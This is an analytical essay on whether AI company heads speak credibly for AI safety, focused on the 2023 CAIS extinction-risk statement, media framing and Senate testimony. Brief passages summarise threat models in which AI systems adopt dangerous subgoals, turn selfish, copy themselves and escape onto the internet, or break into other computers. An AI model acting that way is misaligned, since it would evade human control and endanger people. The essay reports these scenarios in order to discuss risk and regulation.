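# Who speaks for AI safety: company heads and the 2023 extinction-risk statement

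## What it means to speak for AI safety

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The most serious harm it considers is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. In surveys, the term often also includes a permanent loss of human control. Since 2023, the best-known people to raise the possibility of extinction in public have been the company heads, the chief executives of the firms that build the most capable AI, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In May 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, that warned of extinction from AI, and they continued to build advanced AI afterwards.

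People who warn the public about a dangerous product usually come from outside the industry that sells it. But heads of AI companies signed the 2023 extinction-risk statement, and readers had to decide in what capacity they were speaking. A chief executive might be passing on the fears of a profession, stating a company's position, or reporting what the company's AI systems can do. Whether the executives' signatures made the warning more or less credible depends a good deal on which of these readers thought they were doing.

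### The warning before 2023

Worry about machines becoming dominant is much older than the organised AI safety movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that the dominance of machines would come nearer as they grew more efficient. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the organised movement to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.

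*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how a community formed around these ideas from the early 2000s. Its members met on web forums, advised one another on careers, published forecasts and research, and ran prize competitions. In 2022 the community also received large sums from the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire. Much of this activity took place outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world and may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

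AI safety gained academic standing slowly. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They partly blamed the idea's history as a science-fiction trope, which press coverage kept reviving and which deterred some academics. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), AI safety was still a "nascent research community" with no independent conference, although Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had endorsed it.

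Very few researchers spoke publicly about AI's risks, but a fair number expressed concern when asked. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if machines came to outperform people at every task. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one.

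In 2022 the organisers of the *AI Safety Arguments Competition* offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI risk is real and important, including one-liners of 25 words or fewer. The organisers wanted arguments for policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers. One commenter complained that the contest paid for arguments "optimized to be convincing (rather than true)", and only for one side of the case. The rules did bar misleading entries, and the judges were to weigh soundness as well as effect. The entries show how much the movement felt it needed famous names. Entrants quoted Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. One quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who recalled that ten or twelve years earlier the whole notion of artificial general intelligence had been "lunatic fringe".

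The organisers released the results in *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials*, writing that very few technologists, researchers or policymakers were thinking seriously about existential safety. They hoped more public discussion would shift the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as respectable. At the end of that year, a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, set aside $50,000 for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk. The announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, called it the first workshop at a top conference to discuss such risks explicitly. CAIS lists the workshop among its projects on its *Field Building* page.

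Executives were among the intended audiences because they would be making the decisions. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that whoever directs AI development will have to choose which and how many safety features to include, and that researchers can prepare for this by making those features cheaper. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) surveyed six years of campaigns that AI researchers had aimed at their employers, colleagues and governments, and concluded that the successes had depended on a shared culture and the bargaining power of scarce talent. Both accounts treat company heads as people to persuade or pressure, and neither describes them as speaking for AI safety themselves.

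### Scallops and their spokesmen

Sociologists of science have a vocabulary for alliances of this sort, and the standard case study is *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986). It follows three marine biologists who tried to restock the scallops of St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany, during the 1970s. In Japan they had seen scallop larvae fix themselves to collectors hung in the sea, where they grew out of reach of predators. Nobody knew whether the French species, *Pecten maximus*, would do the same. The biologists set out to make that question matter to everyone else. They argued that the fishermen's income in ten years' time, other scientists' knowledge of scallops, and the survival of the scallops themselves all depended on finding out how the larvae anchor.

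Enrolment means bringing an outside party into a project by linking its interests to the project's aims. Callon uses the word for the point at which the parties accept the roles the project has given them. In his study, the fishermen's delegates saw charts of the shrinking stock and agreed without discussion. Scientific colleagues accepted the early results on condition that the biologists acknowledged previous work. The larvae took the longest and required repeated trials of depth, current and netting material. The 2022 contest was an attempt to enrol technology executives, among others, in this sense.

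In the bay, a few individuals stood in for many. About a hundred larvae in the nets convinced the scientists about an uncountable population on the sea floor. A few delegates answered for all the fishermen, and a handful of colleagues at conferences answered for the discipline. By November 1974, three men in a lecture theatre in Brest were speaking for all three groups. Callon deliberately describes people and shellfish in the same terms, so that counting larvae becomes a kind of counting votes, since both give a silent mass a spokesman. He adds that to speak for others is "to first silence" them.

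The three biologists could speak for the bay only until those they spoke for stopped behaving as the biologists had said they would. In the following years the collectors came up empty. One Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged up the young scallops that the biologists had laid down in a protected part of the bay, ignoring the long-term plan that their own delegates had accepted. Colleagues, the laboratory's director and the project's funders grew sceptical.

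Latour's *Science in Action* (1987) turned this into a general account. It defines a spokesperson as "someone who speaks for others who, or which, do not speak", whether those others are people or things. Doubting a spokesperson is harder than doubting someone who speaks only for themselves, because the sceptic also has to take on everything that stands behind the speaker. A sceptic can test the link by checking whether the represented bear out what the speaker has said about them. Latour calls such a test a trial of strength, and the empty collectors amounted to one. Listeners treat a speaker who passes as a mere mouthpiece for the facts, and conclude that one who fails was voicing private wishes all along. Neither verdict is final, but testing takes resources, since a sceptic who keeps disputing a laboratory's results ends up needing a better laboratory.

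### Whom a company head might speak for

Callon and Latour focus mostly on the speaker and the represented. The political theorist Michael Saward adds the audience. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), he argues that representation is a claim that somebody makes and others accept or reject, never simply a fact that an election produces. A *maker* presents a *subject*, the would-be representative, to an *audience* as standing for an *object*. The object is a picture of some group, and the *referent* is the group as it actually is. One of his examples is the claim that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of debt-ridden societies to western politicians. Nobody elected Bono, and somebody other than Bono may be making the claim. Because the picture is always selective, members of the group can "read back" the claim and ask who gave this person the right to say what the group wants.

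CAIS made a representative claim in this sense when it published the 2023 statement with company heads among the signatories, and so did the journalists who reported it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites an article whose headline attributed the warning to "Industry Leaders", although academics had signed too. People can base several representative claims on the same signature, and each claim may need different evidence.

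The 2016 survey lends some support to a speaker who claims to represent worried researchers, but the same respondents gave a median probability of 25% to a good outcome and 20% to an extremely good one. The speaker can fairly say that many researchers see a small but serious chance of catastrophe, but not that the whole field expects doom. If the researchers disown the speaker, as the speaker's own employees are well placed to do, the claim to represent them fails, even if the danger is exactly as described.

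Speaking for the industry looks easier, since a chief executive can commit at least one firm, but that authority doesn't extend to other companies. If the head of a rival firm calls the danger imaginary, or refuses to join a promise made in the industry's name, the warning represents only the views of those who signed it.

Company heads are in a different position when they speak about the machines. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, which amends Saward's theory, distinguishes acting for someone from portraying something *as* something. Hardly anyone thinks company heads act for their companies' models, but they do portray the models as dangerous, and they are well placed to do so. Outsiders can question a model once it is on sale, but the company's staff can also examine its training and unreleased versions. To match that access, a sceptic would need the better laboratory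 that Latour describes.

Latour also held, however, that spokespersons draw their strength from the presence of what they represent. The biologists could haul up their nets, but nobody can exhibit a machine able to kill everyone. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that the systems then in use were too limited to pose an existential risk. A company head who warns of extinction combines a report on existing systems with a forecast about later ones, and private access helps far more with the report than with the forecast. Independent tests can refute the report fairly quickly, but the forecast is much harder to refute.

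That leaves the public, who appointed none of these speakers. A warning about extinction is still naturally heard as a warning on everybody's behalf, because extinction would affect everybody. For such cases, Saward advises in *What's going on in representation* asking what the people spoken for make of the claim and whether they get a chance to answer it. They may well share the fear but object to the speaker or to the remedy proposed in their name.

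Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. An employee revolt would not be evidence that the models are harmless, and being right about the models would not give an executive a mandate to decide how much risk other people should bear.

### Competence and trustworthiness

For some seventy years, psychologists have studied whether audiences accept a speaker. Crano and Riffat, in *The Demise of Trust*, trace this work to Carl Hovland's group at Yale, which in the early 1950s treated trust in the source as indispensable to persuasion. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of studies, found that more credible sources are generally more persuasive, though high credibility is a liability under certain conditions.

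In this literature, credibility consists of competence, the knowledge and ability to be accurate, and trustworthiness, the motivation to be truthful. Fiske and Dupree argue in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences* that people quickly decide whether a speaker is on their side, and only then judge whether the speaker is competent.

Company heads do well on competence because they run the laboratories, but less well on trustworthiness. Smithsonian magazine's *Americans See Scientists As Smart, But Not Trustworthy* reports that when Princeton researchers asked Americans about 42 common occupations, they rated chief executives, lawyers and accountants as competent but lacking in warmth. They rated scientists similarly. *'Follow the science'*, which deals with trust in experts during the coronavirus pandemic, also cites studies in which people rate scientists'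 competence above their benevolence and integrity. So the academics who warned about AI before 2023 had no great advantage in warmth over company heads. These are stereotypes of whole occupations, and they reveal little about how people judge a particular executive on a particular subject.

The bigger difference is probably in the motives that listeners can plausibly attribute to the speaker. *Controversy matters* explains that people routinely guess why someone is telling them something and judge the speaker by that guess. In one experiment it describes, members of the public thought that a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when the scientist only reported findings. When a company head warns of extinction, several motives are plausible. The warning may be sincere. It may look like a statement against interest, which is more believable because it ought to harm the person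 making it. It may equally look like a boast about the product, or a bid for regulatory capture, in which the rules end up serving the firms they bind. Listeners have less reason to suspect either of the last two motives in a professor with no stake in an AI company.

The two parts of credibility are also hard to separate for a company head, because the job supplies both the knowledge and the stake. An executive who resigned and sold every share would remove one reason for suspicion, but most of their inside knowledge would be out of date within a few generations of models.

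## The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement signed by more than 350 people. They declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed that risk "alongside" other "societal-scale" dangers, with pandemics and nuclear war as the examples. The statement contains no probability, date, cause or policy, and it makes no one responsible for acting. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a report from the German public broadcaster DW, listed most of these gaps the same day.

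### What a signatory accepts

Mitigating a risk means making it smaller or less damaging. A signatory therefore accepts that people can do something about the danger, which rules out anyone who thinks extinction by AI is impossible or certain. But the word covers incompatible remedies. Some people would say a company mitigates the risk by giving up advanced AI, while others would say it does so by hurrying to build advanced AI before rivals it considers careless.

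The statement gives neither a probability nor a date for the "risk of extinction." Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sign alongside someone who puts it at one in two, since even a small chance of losing everyone would justify some effort to reduce it. People who expect the danger in five years can also sign with people who expect it in a hundred.

"From AI" is just as broad. It covers machines that turn on people and people who use machines to kill, so a signatory needs to believe in only one way AI could cause extinction and doesn't have to say which. Bova reports that CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed some causes in an email, including AI-made bioweapons, global misinformation, and a dependence on AI that would make it hard to switch off. CAIS had also just posted a summary of the views of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. According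 to DW, Bengio described four routes to disaster. A malicious person could give an AI a harmful instruction, or a well-meaning one could specify a goal badly. An AI could adopt dangerous subgoals while pursuing a harmless goal, or something like evolutionary pressure could make AIs more selfish.

A signatory to the words "should be a global priority" accepts that the problem deserves serious attention worldwide, but "a" priority need not rank above poverty or climate change. "Global" could mean that governments should act together or simply that everyone has a stake. Hendrycks took the stronger reading in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he called for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war, but the signatories had signed only the one-sentence statement.

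The word "alongside" places AI in a category with pandemics and nuclear war without implying that the three are equally likely or deserve equal funding. "Societal-scale" is also looser than extinction, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could be catastrophic and still leave survivors. Governments already run agencies and negotiate treaties to deal with pandemics and nuclear weapons, so the comparison suggests public action without calling for it. Much of this caution was gone within a day. The headline on CAIS's own release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the New York Times described it as "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. The Independent's headline was "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn".

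### Why CAIS chose one sentence

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge who had co-written the 2020 report on existential safety, suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter to draw a broader consensus. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the risk of human extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

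The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave a similar reason in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*. People found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. A belief is common knowledge when people hold it, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. The 2016 survey had already found that many machine-learning researchers saw some chance of catastrophe. Unlike survey answers, a public list of names can show their colleagues that it is safe to say so aloud.

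Hendrycks described the problem in much the same way to Roose (2023) for *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, the New York Times report on the statement. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and called the signing a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private.

If a statement is meant to show how many people share a worry, each extra clause gives somebody a reason not to sign. Hendrycks told Meyer that with a longer text "people might object to small details" (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023). He told Roose that he had not wanted to offer a menu of 30 possible interventions, because it would dilute the message.

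He had a recent example of the problems a longer text could face. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI, had published the pause letter, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, as did more than a thousand others at first and more than 31,000 by the end of May, according to CIO Dive. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies would have had to pause, did not sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

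Many who did sign also had reservations. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told a Senate hearing that he had taken the letter "spiritually not literally". *Why They're Worried* (2023), an interview study of signatories, found that very few had signed because they thought a pause might follow, and that few agreed with all or even most of the text. One interviewee doubted that any signatory would "actually expect a six-month pause". The interviews covered only signatories, so they do not show why others did not sign. They do show that signing a detailed demand can be poor evidence that a person wants what it calls for.

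The 2023 statement largely avoids that difficulty. A reader can fairly assume that each signatory meant all 22 words, because they contain so little to disagree with. But the reader also learns almost nothing about what any signatory would do.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and thought they had different effects. "Our letter mainstreamed pausing, this mainstreams extinction," he said, as quoted in SBS's *AI could lead to extinction of humanity, risk should be 'global priority'*.

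### Who signed and who stayed away

According to Roose, CAIS first showed the text to a few high-profile experts, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The text then reached several of the major laboratories, where some employees signed. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. This was enrolment in Callon's sense, and the order probably helped, because signing after Hinton was less risky for an executive than signing first.

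More than 100 of the signatories at release were professors of AI. The list began with Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with a third researcher. The next three names were Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These three company heads made up less than one per cent of the names.

CAIS also drew attention to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and to signatories who had written standard AI textbooks, including Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed too. Signatories from outside computing included a former president of Estonia, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Meyer asked McKibben whether he was drawing attention away from the climate. McKibben replied that the world had ignored climate warnings 35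 years earlier, and that he hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

The most conspicuous absentee among the scientists was Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, who led AI research at Meta. CAIS remarked in its release that no leaders from Meta had signed, although a later copy of the list does include one of the company's research scientists. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or from its partner Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Musk and Wozniak, the celebrities of the pause letter, were missing as well. Microsoft's leadership did not speak with one voice. Scott had signed, but in June the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". (AGI, artificial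 general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks.)

The list is therefore good evidence that the heads of three leading laboratories and many academics took extinction risk seriously. It is much weaker evidence of the industry's view, because the heads of Meta and Microsoft did not sign. Academics also disagreed. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers the following week, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that he really respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see "any meaningful risk for our extinction". Ng was writing to people who follow AI closely, and the signatories he named as people he respected were the two scientists, not company heads.

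### One sentence, many policies

The signatories included people who wanted incompatible things. Worley (2023), in *Statement on AI Risk*, noted with approval that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the movement that had warned about AI for two decades, had signed after declining to sign the pause letter. Altman, who ran the company that had released ChatGPT, had done the same.

A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had called for cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research, and an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman also supported government licences for makers of the largest models. Bengio wanted to forbid AI systems, for the time being, from pursuing any goals in the real world. Krueger, in his later testimony, asked governments to slow or pause AI development internationally, and suggested that one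 simple way to stop the race was to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Unlike Altman's plan, Krueger's would make it very hard for OpenAI to survive.

According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the statement was short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Hendrycks had left the policies for later and hoped the statement would prompt people to think about them.

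Readers also read a policy into the statement. Connor Leahy, the head of the London AI company Conjecture, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report for Australia's ABC, that people in the industry had made an "explicit statement" that they were willing to be regulated and wanted to be. The May statement does not mention regulation. Leahy may have been thinking of Altman's request to the Senate two weeks earlier, but anyone who heard the two together could easily take the signatures as support for new laws.

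In a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called CAIS's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funding, so there was no evidence for or against his speculation.

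Meyer thought the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for the executives, because they could advertise the power of their technology without agreeing to anything that might limit their options. He offered no evidence about their motives, and Altman, at least, was publicly proposing licences at the time. But Meyer was right that signing didn't limit their options, because no later decision by a signatory, short of denying the risk altogether, could clearly break a promise in the sentence. An insincere executive could have signed it as easily as a sincere one, so the signature is weak evidence of sincerity.

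### From "scientists" to "industry leaders"

CAIS presented the statement as a warning from scientists. The headline of its press release began "Top AI Scientists Warn", and the first sentence named Hinton and Bengio before Altman and Hassabis. The New York Times used "Industry Leaders Warn" in its headline. Roose opened with a group of industry leaders and the technology "they were building", and introduced the three company heads a paragraph before the two scientists.

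Other outlets made similar choices. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) attributed the warning to "industry professionals", and CNN (2023) attributed it to "top industry leaders" before mentioning academics. Vincent called the signatories "the world's biggest creators of artificial intelligence" and described them as "screaming in unison". DW put "Top AI executives" in its headline, though the story correctly placed Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list. By 5 June, IT Brew (2023) was running the headline "AI CEOs sign statement" and comparing the list to a who's who of corporate leaders. Some coverage mentioned scientists first. Cheddar wrote of "scientists and tech industry leaders", though it then named Altman before Hinton.

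The obvious explanation is news value: scientists had warned about AI before, but a manufacturer warning that its own product might kill everyone was new. Roose remarked on the "unusual position" of executives who were racing to build a technology while asking for tighter regulation of it. The signatories these outlets named were real, but someone who read only the headlines would have thought the statement came from the AI industry, when professors of AI outnumbered the heads of the three laboratories by more than thirty to one.

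This changed the motives that readers could suspect. The web address of the Los Angeles Times story, which may preserve an earlier headline, ends with the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The story quoted the paper's technology columnist, Brian Merchant, who had written in March, two months before the statement, that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. Merchant's suspicion of Altman carried over to the statement because Altman had signed it. The same suspicion is much harder to apply to Hinton, who had just given up his job at Google.

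Studies of news coverage suggest that stories about extinction risk were coming to quote the same kinds of people as other AI reporting. According to a University of Nottingham blog post on the British press, "existential risk" entered the news in 2012, when the astronomer Martin Rees and two others set up a research centre on the subject at Cambridge. Rees and the centre then dominated the discussion for some time.

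Industry led coverage of AI in general years before the statement. Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which covers eight months of reporting in six British outlets in 2018, found that industry supplied about a third of sources, more than any other group and nearly double academia's share. A later review of research, Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, concluded that AI coverage as a whole was still led by industry and, despite the headlines about extinction, far from dominated by negative angles.

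*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers used software to label the type of situation, such as a warning, in each of some 49,000 sentences about AI, and the role each participant played in it. Coverage rose tenfold after the release. Experts and political leaders became more central to it, and journalists associated AI more closely with danger. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, a day after the statement, so the shift was well under way before the company heads signed.

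British newspapers often failed to distinguish professors from executives when they cited "experts" on AI. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, gathered 196 articles that touched on AI as an existential threat in the six months up to 30 May 2023 and read five of them closely, including the Independent's report on the statement. Altman, Musk and Hinton came up frequently. Most of the articles treated academics and technology leaders as one group of experts, and only one of the five questioned the motives of the people giving the warning. Five articles are a small sample, and Horváthová says she opposes the focus on distant catastrophes. Her finding about motives also contrasts with the statement's reception in the United States, where Meyer and the Los Angeles Times raised the question of motives on the first day.

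The clearest count of who gets quoted is in Barakat (2024), *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, which examined a sample of the New York Times's AI coverage from January to March 2024. Of the people the Times quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, and the rest came from government, academia, civil society and elsewhere. The sample covers AI news of every kind, so it doesn't show who was quoted on extinction in particular. Barakat also found that various articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

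## Company heads before legislators and the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 statement did not explain how AI might cause extinction or propose a way to prevent it. Company heads said more about both when they addressed legislators and diplomats. Altman and Amodei each testified to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, Altman returned to the Senate in 2025, and both men spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Their fears and requests changed considerably over those three years.

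### Altman asks for a licence

Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 16 May 2023, two weeks before CAIS published the statement. Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified beside him. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read in his voice.

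Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed three, according to the rush transcript that Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. The government would set safety standards as tests that a model had to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the models against those standards, so that nobody had to rely on the company's or the agency's own assessment.

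Altman's written submission, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was milder. It suggested that the government "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" above a capability threshold. He did not ask for a new agency, and he left the standards to a process that would draw on many experts and organisations. He also wanted policymakers to consider how licensing could work worldwide. Much of the document describes OpenAI's products and precautions, including an AI email tool that a pool installer with dyslexia used to win a $260,000 contract.

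Several senators asked who would need a licence. Altman told Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that went into a model, but that he would prefer a list of capabilities. His examples were the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents. Small companies, academic researchers and open-source projects would mostly fall below the threshold. He told Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, and that the models of 2023 did not need it. So Altman was asking the government to regulate his own company and a few rivals, but mostly for models that none of them had yet built.

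Montgomery, speaking for IBM, instead argued for rules on particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She told Lindsey Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary, but later agreed with Cory Booker that she could imagine one. Dick Durbin still heard the companies as all asking for regulation, and said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

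### How extinction came up

Blumenthal raised the subject almost by accident. He quoted an earlier remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

Altman talked about jobs in his answer. He expected a significant effect that nobody could predict precisely, called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature", and said he was optimistic about the work people would do in future. He did not correct the senator's reading of the quotation. When Marcus's turn came, he said he didn't believe employment was Altman's worst fear, and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to reply.

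Altman's reply became the best-known moment of the hearing. He said his worst fear was that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", but didn't say that it could kill everyone.

Kennedy gave Altman another chance to discuss extinction when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, deliberately or not, to "kill all of us". Altman said that his proposed safety standards should focus on that hypothesis. This was the closest he came to discussing extinction, though he was responding to a scenario Kennedy had supplied. Near the end, Altman said that the hearing had mostly dealt with current risks, which he thought appropriate, and asked the senators to spend time on more capable systems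 as well.

Altman's sworn testimony was much more cautious than the one-sentence statement he signed two weeks later. He may have been avoiding a subject that sounded like science fiction, or he may just have been answering senators who mostly asked about elections, copyright, privacy and children. People who remember him warning Congress of human extinction are probably merging the hearing with the statement.

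### A critic in the next chair

Marcus's testimony was the most useful for judging Altman. He told the senators that the big technology companies' plan amounted to "trust us", and asked why anyone should when so much money was at stake. He pointed out that OpenAI had promised to work free of any need for financial return, but seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft. He wanted independent scientists to examine models before release and companies to make a safety case, as drug makers must do for the Food and Drug Administration.

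Marcus also vouched for Altman. He said that he had sat this close to Altman only once before, and that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" in a way television didn't convey. This helped Altman more than anything he could have said for himself, because Marcus disagreed with him about a great deal and gained nothing by vouching for him. But it was only Marcus's impression of Altman's manner, and even a sincere witness can propose rules that happen to suit his company.

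Senator Peter Welch, who had already decided that Congress needed a new agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman said regulation might slow American industry so much that China or somebody else moved ahead, or it might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should be on OpenAI and Google. Marcus then added the risk of "regulatory capture", by which he meant rules that resembled greenwashing and served to "keep out the little players". Altman had already described much of this problem, which counts against the idea that he was hiding it, but he could still have benefited from it. Later sections discuss whether his plan would have had that effect.

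Other senators had doubts about creating an agency. Josh Hawley said that agencies usually ended up controlled by the interests they were supposed to watch, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that the companies would outmatch a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend people who were qualified. When Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and held no equity in OpenAI.

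The senators were friendly to Altman throughout. Blumenthal thanked him for drawing attention to the pitfalls of AI, and Booker said he believed in Altman's values. They did not push him to slow down. When Hawley asked about the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had proposed, Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 but had seen nothing that would make it too dangerous to train. He wanted audits and safety standards rather than a pause of fixed length, though he expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it didn't understand and would have to stop. Blumenthal compared a pause to sticking one's head in the sand, and Booker said "Nobody's pausing."

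### Amodei beside two academics

Amodei testified before the same subcommittee in July 2023, alongside Bengio and Russell. He said that bias and misinformation were already present and that truly autonomous systems might threaten humanity in the long run, but he concentrated on the risks of the next two or three years. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. They found that the models of the time could fill in some of the steps that textbooks leave out, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei warned that if progress continued, models might soon fill in all of them, which would allow many more people to carry out a large-scale attack.

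He asked for tighter security along the whole AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the finished models on companies' servers. He also wanted powerful new models to be tested and audited before release, and public money for research on how to measure their capabilities.

The two academics put more weight on machines nobody could control. Bengio said human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or more away, might arrive within twenty years, or even within a few. Besides regulation, he wanted governments to fund research into defences against rogue AI. Russell asked for firm prohibitions, under which AI systems would need an off switch and regulators would remove from the market any system that broke into other computers or copied itself without permission.

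All three witnesses wanted binding rules and disagreed mainly about which danger to address first. The danger Amodei considered most urgent required a human attacker, and a company could deal with much of it by testing its models and making them refuse dangerous requests. Bengio and Russell were more worried about danger from the systems themselves, and so from the goal that companies like Anthropic were pursuing. Amodei's warning also relied heavily on a study by his own company, which the senators had no easy way to check.

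Three years later Amodei cited this testimony as an example of Anthropic's support for "well-considered regulation". He said that support had led people to accuse the company of hype, doomerism and regulatory capture.

### The race with China

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. This time he warned that an authoritarian version of AI might prevail over an American-led one. Senator Ted Cruz asked how close China was, and Altman said he thought the American lead was "not a huge amount of time". Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* that Altman wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" to keep that lead. He said the country also needed more chips, training data, energy and supercomputers. "Infrastructure is destiny," he said. The day before, OpenAI had announced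 a plan to extend Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre project, to other countries.

Goldman noted an absence of references to AI safety, which Altman had mentioned dozens of times in 2023. Altman had not turned against regulation altogether, and China had been the first peril he named to Welch. But in 2023 he had raised China as a caution while asking for licences. Now it was his main argument, and he no longer led with a rule that would bind OpenAI.

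The setting partly explains the change. The committee had made competition with China the subject of the hearing, and Altman's fellow witnesses were also executives: Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. None of them had Marcus's reasons to ask about Altman's worst fear. But Altman had prepared written testimony and could have used it to raise the risk of extinction with the people who could regulate AI.

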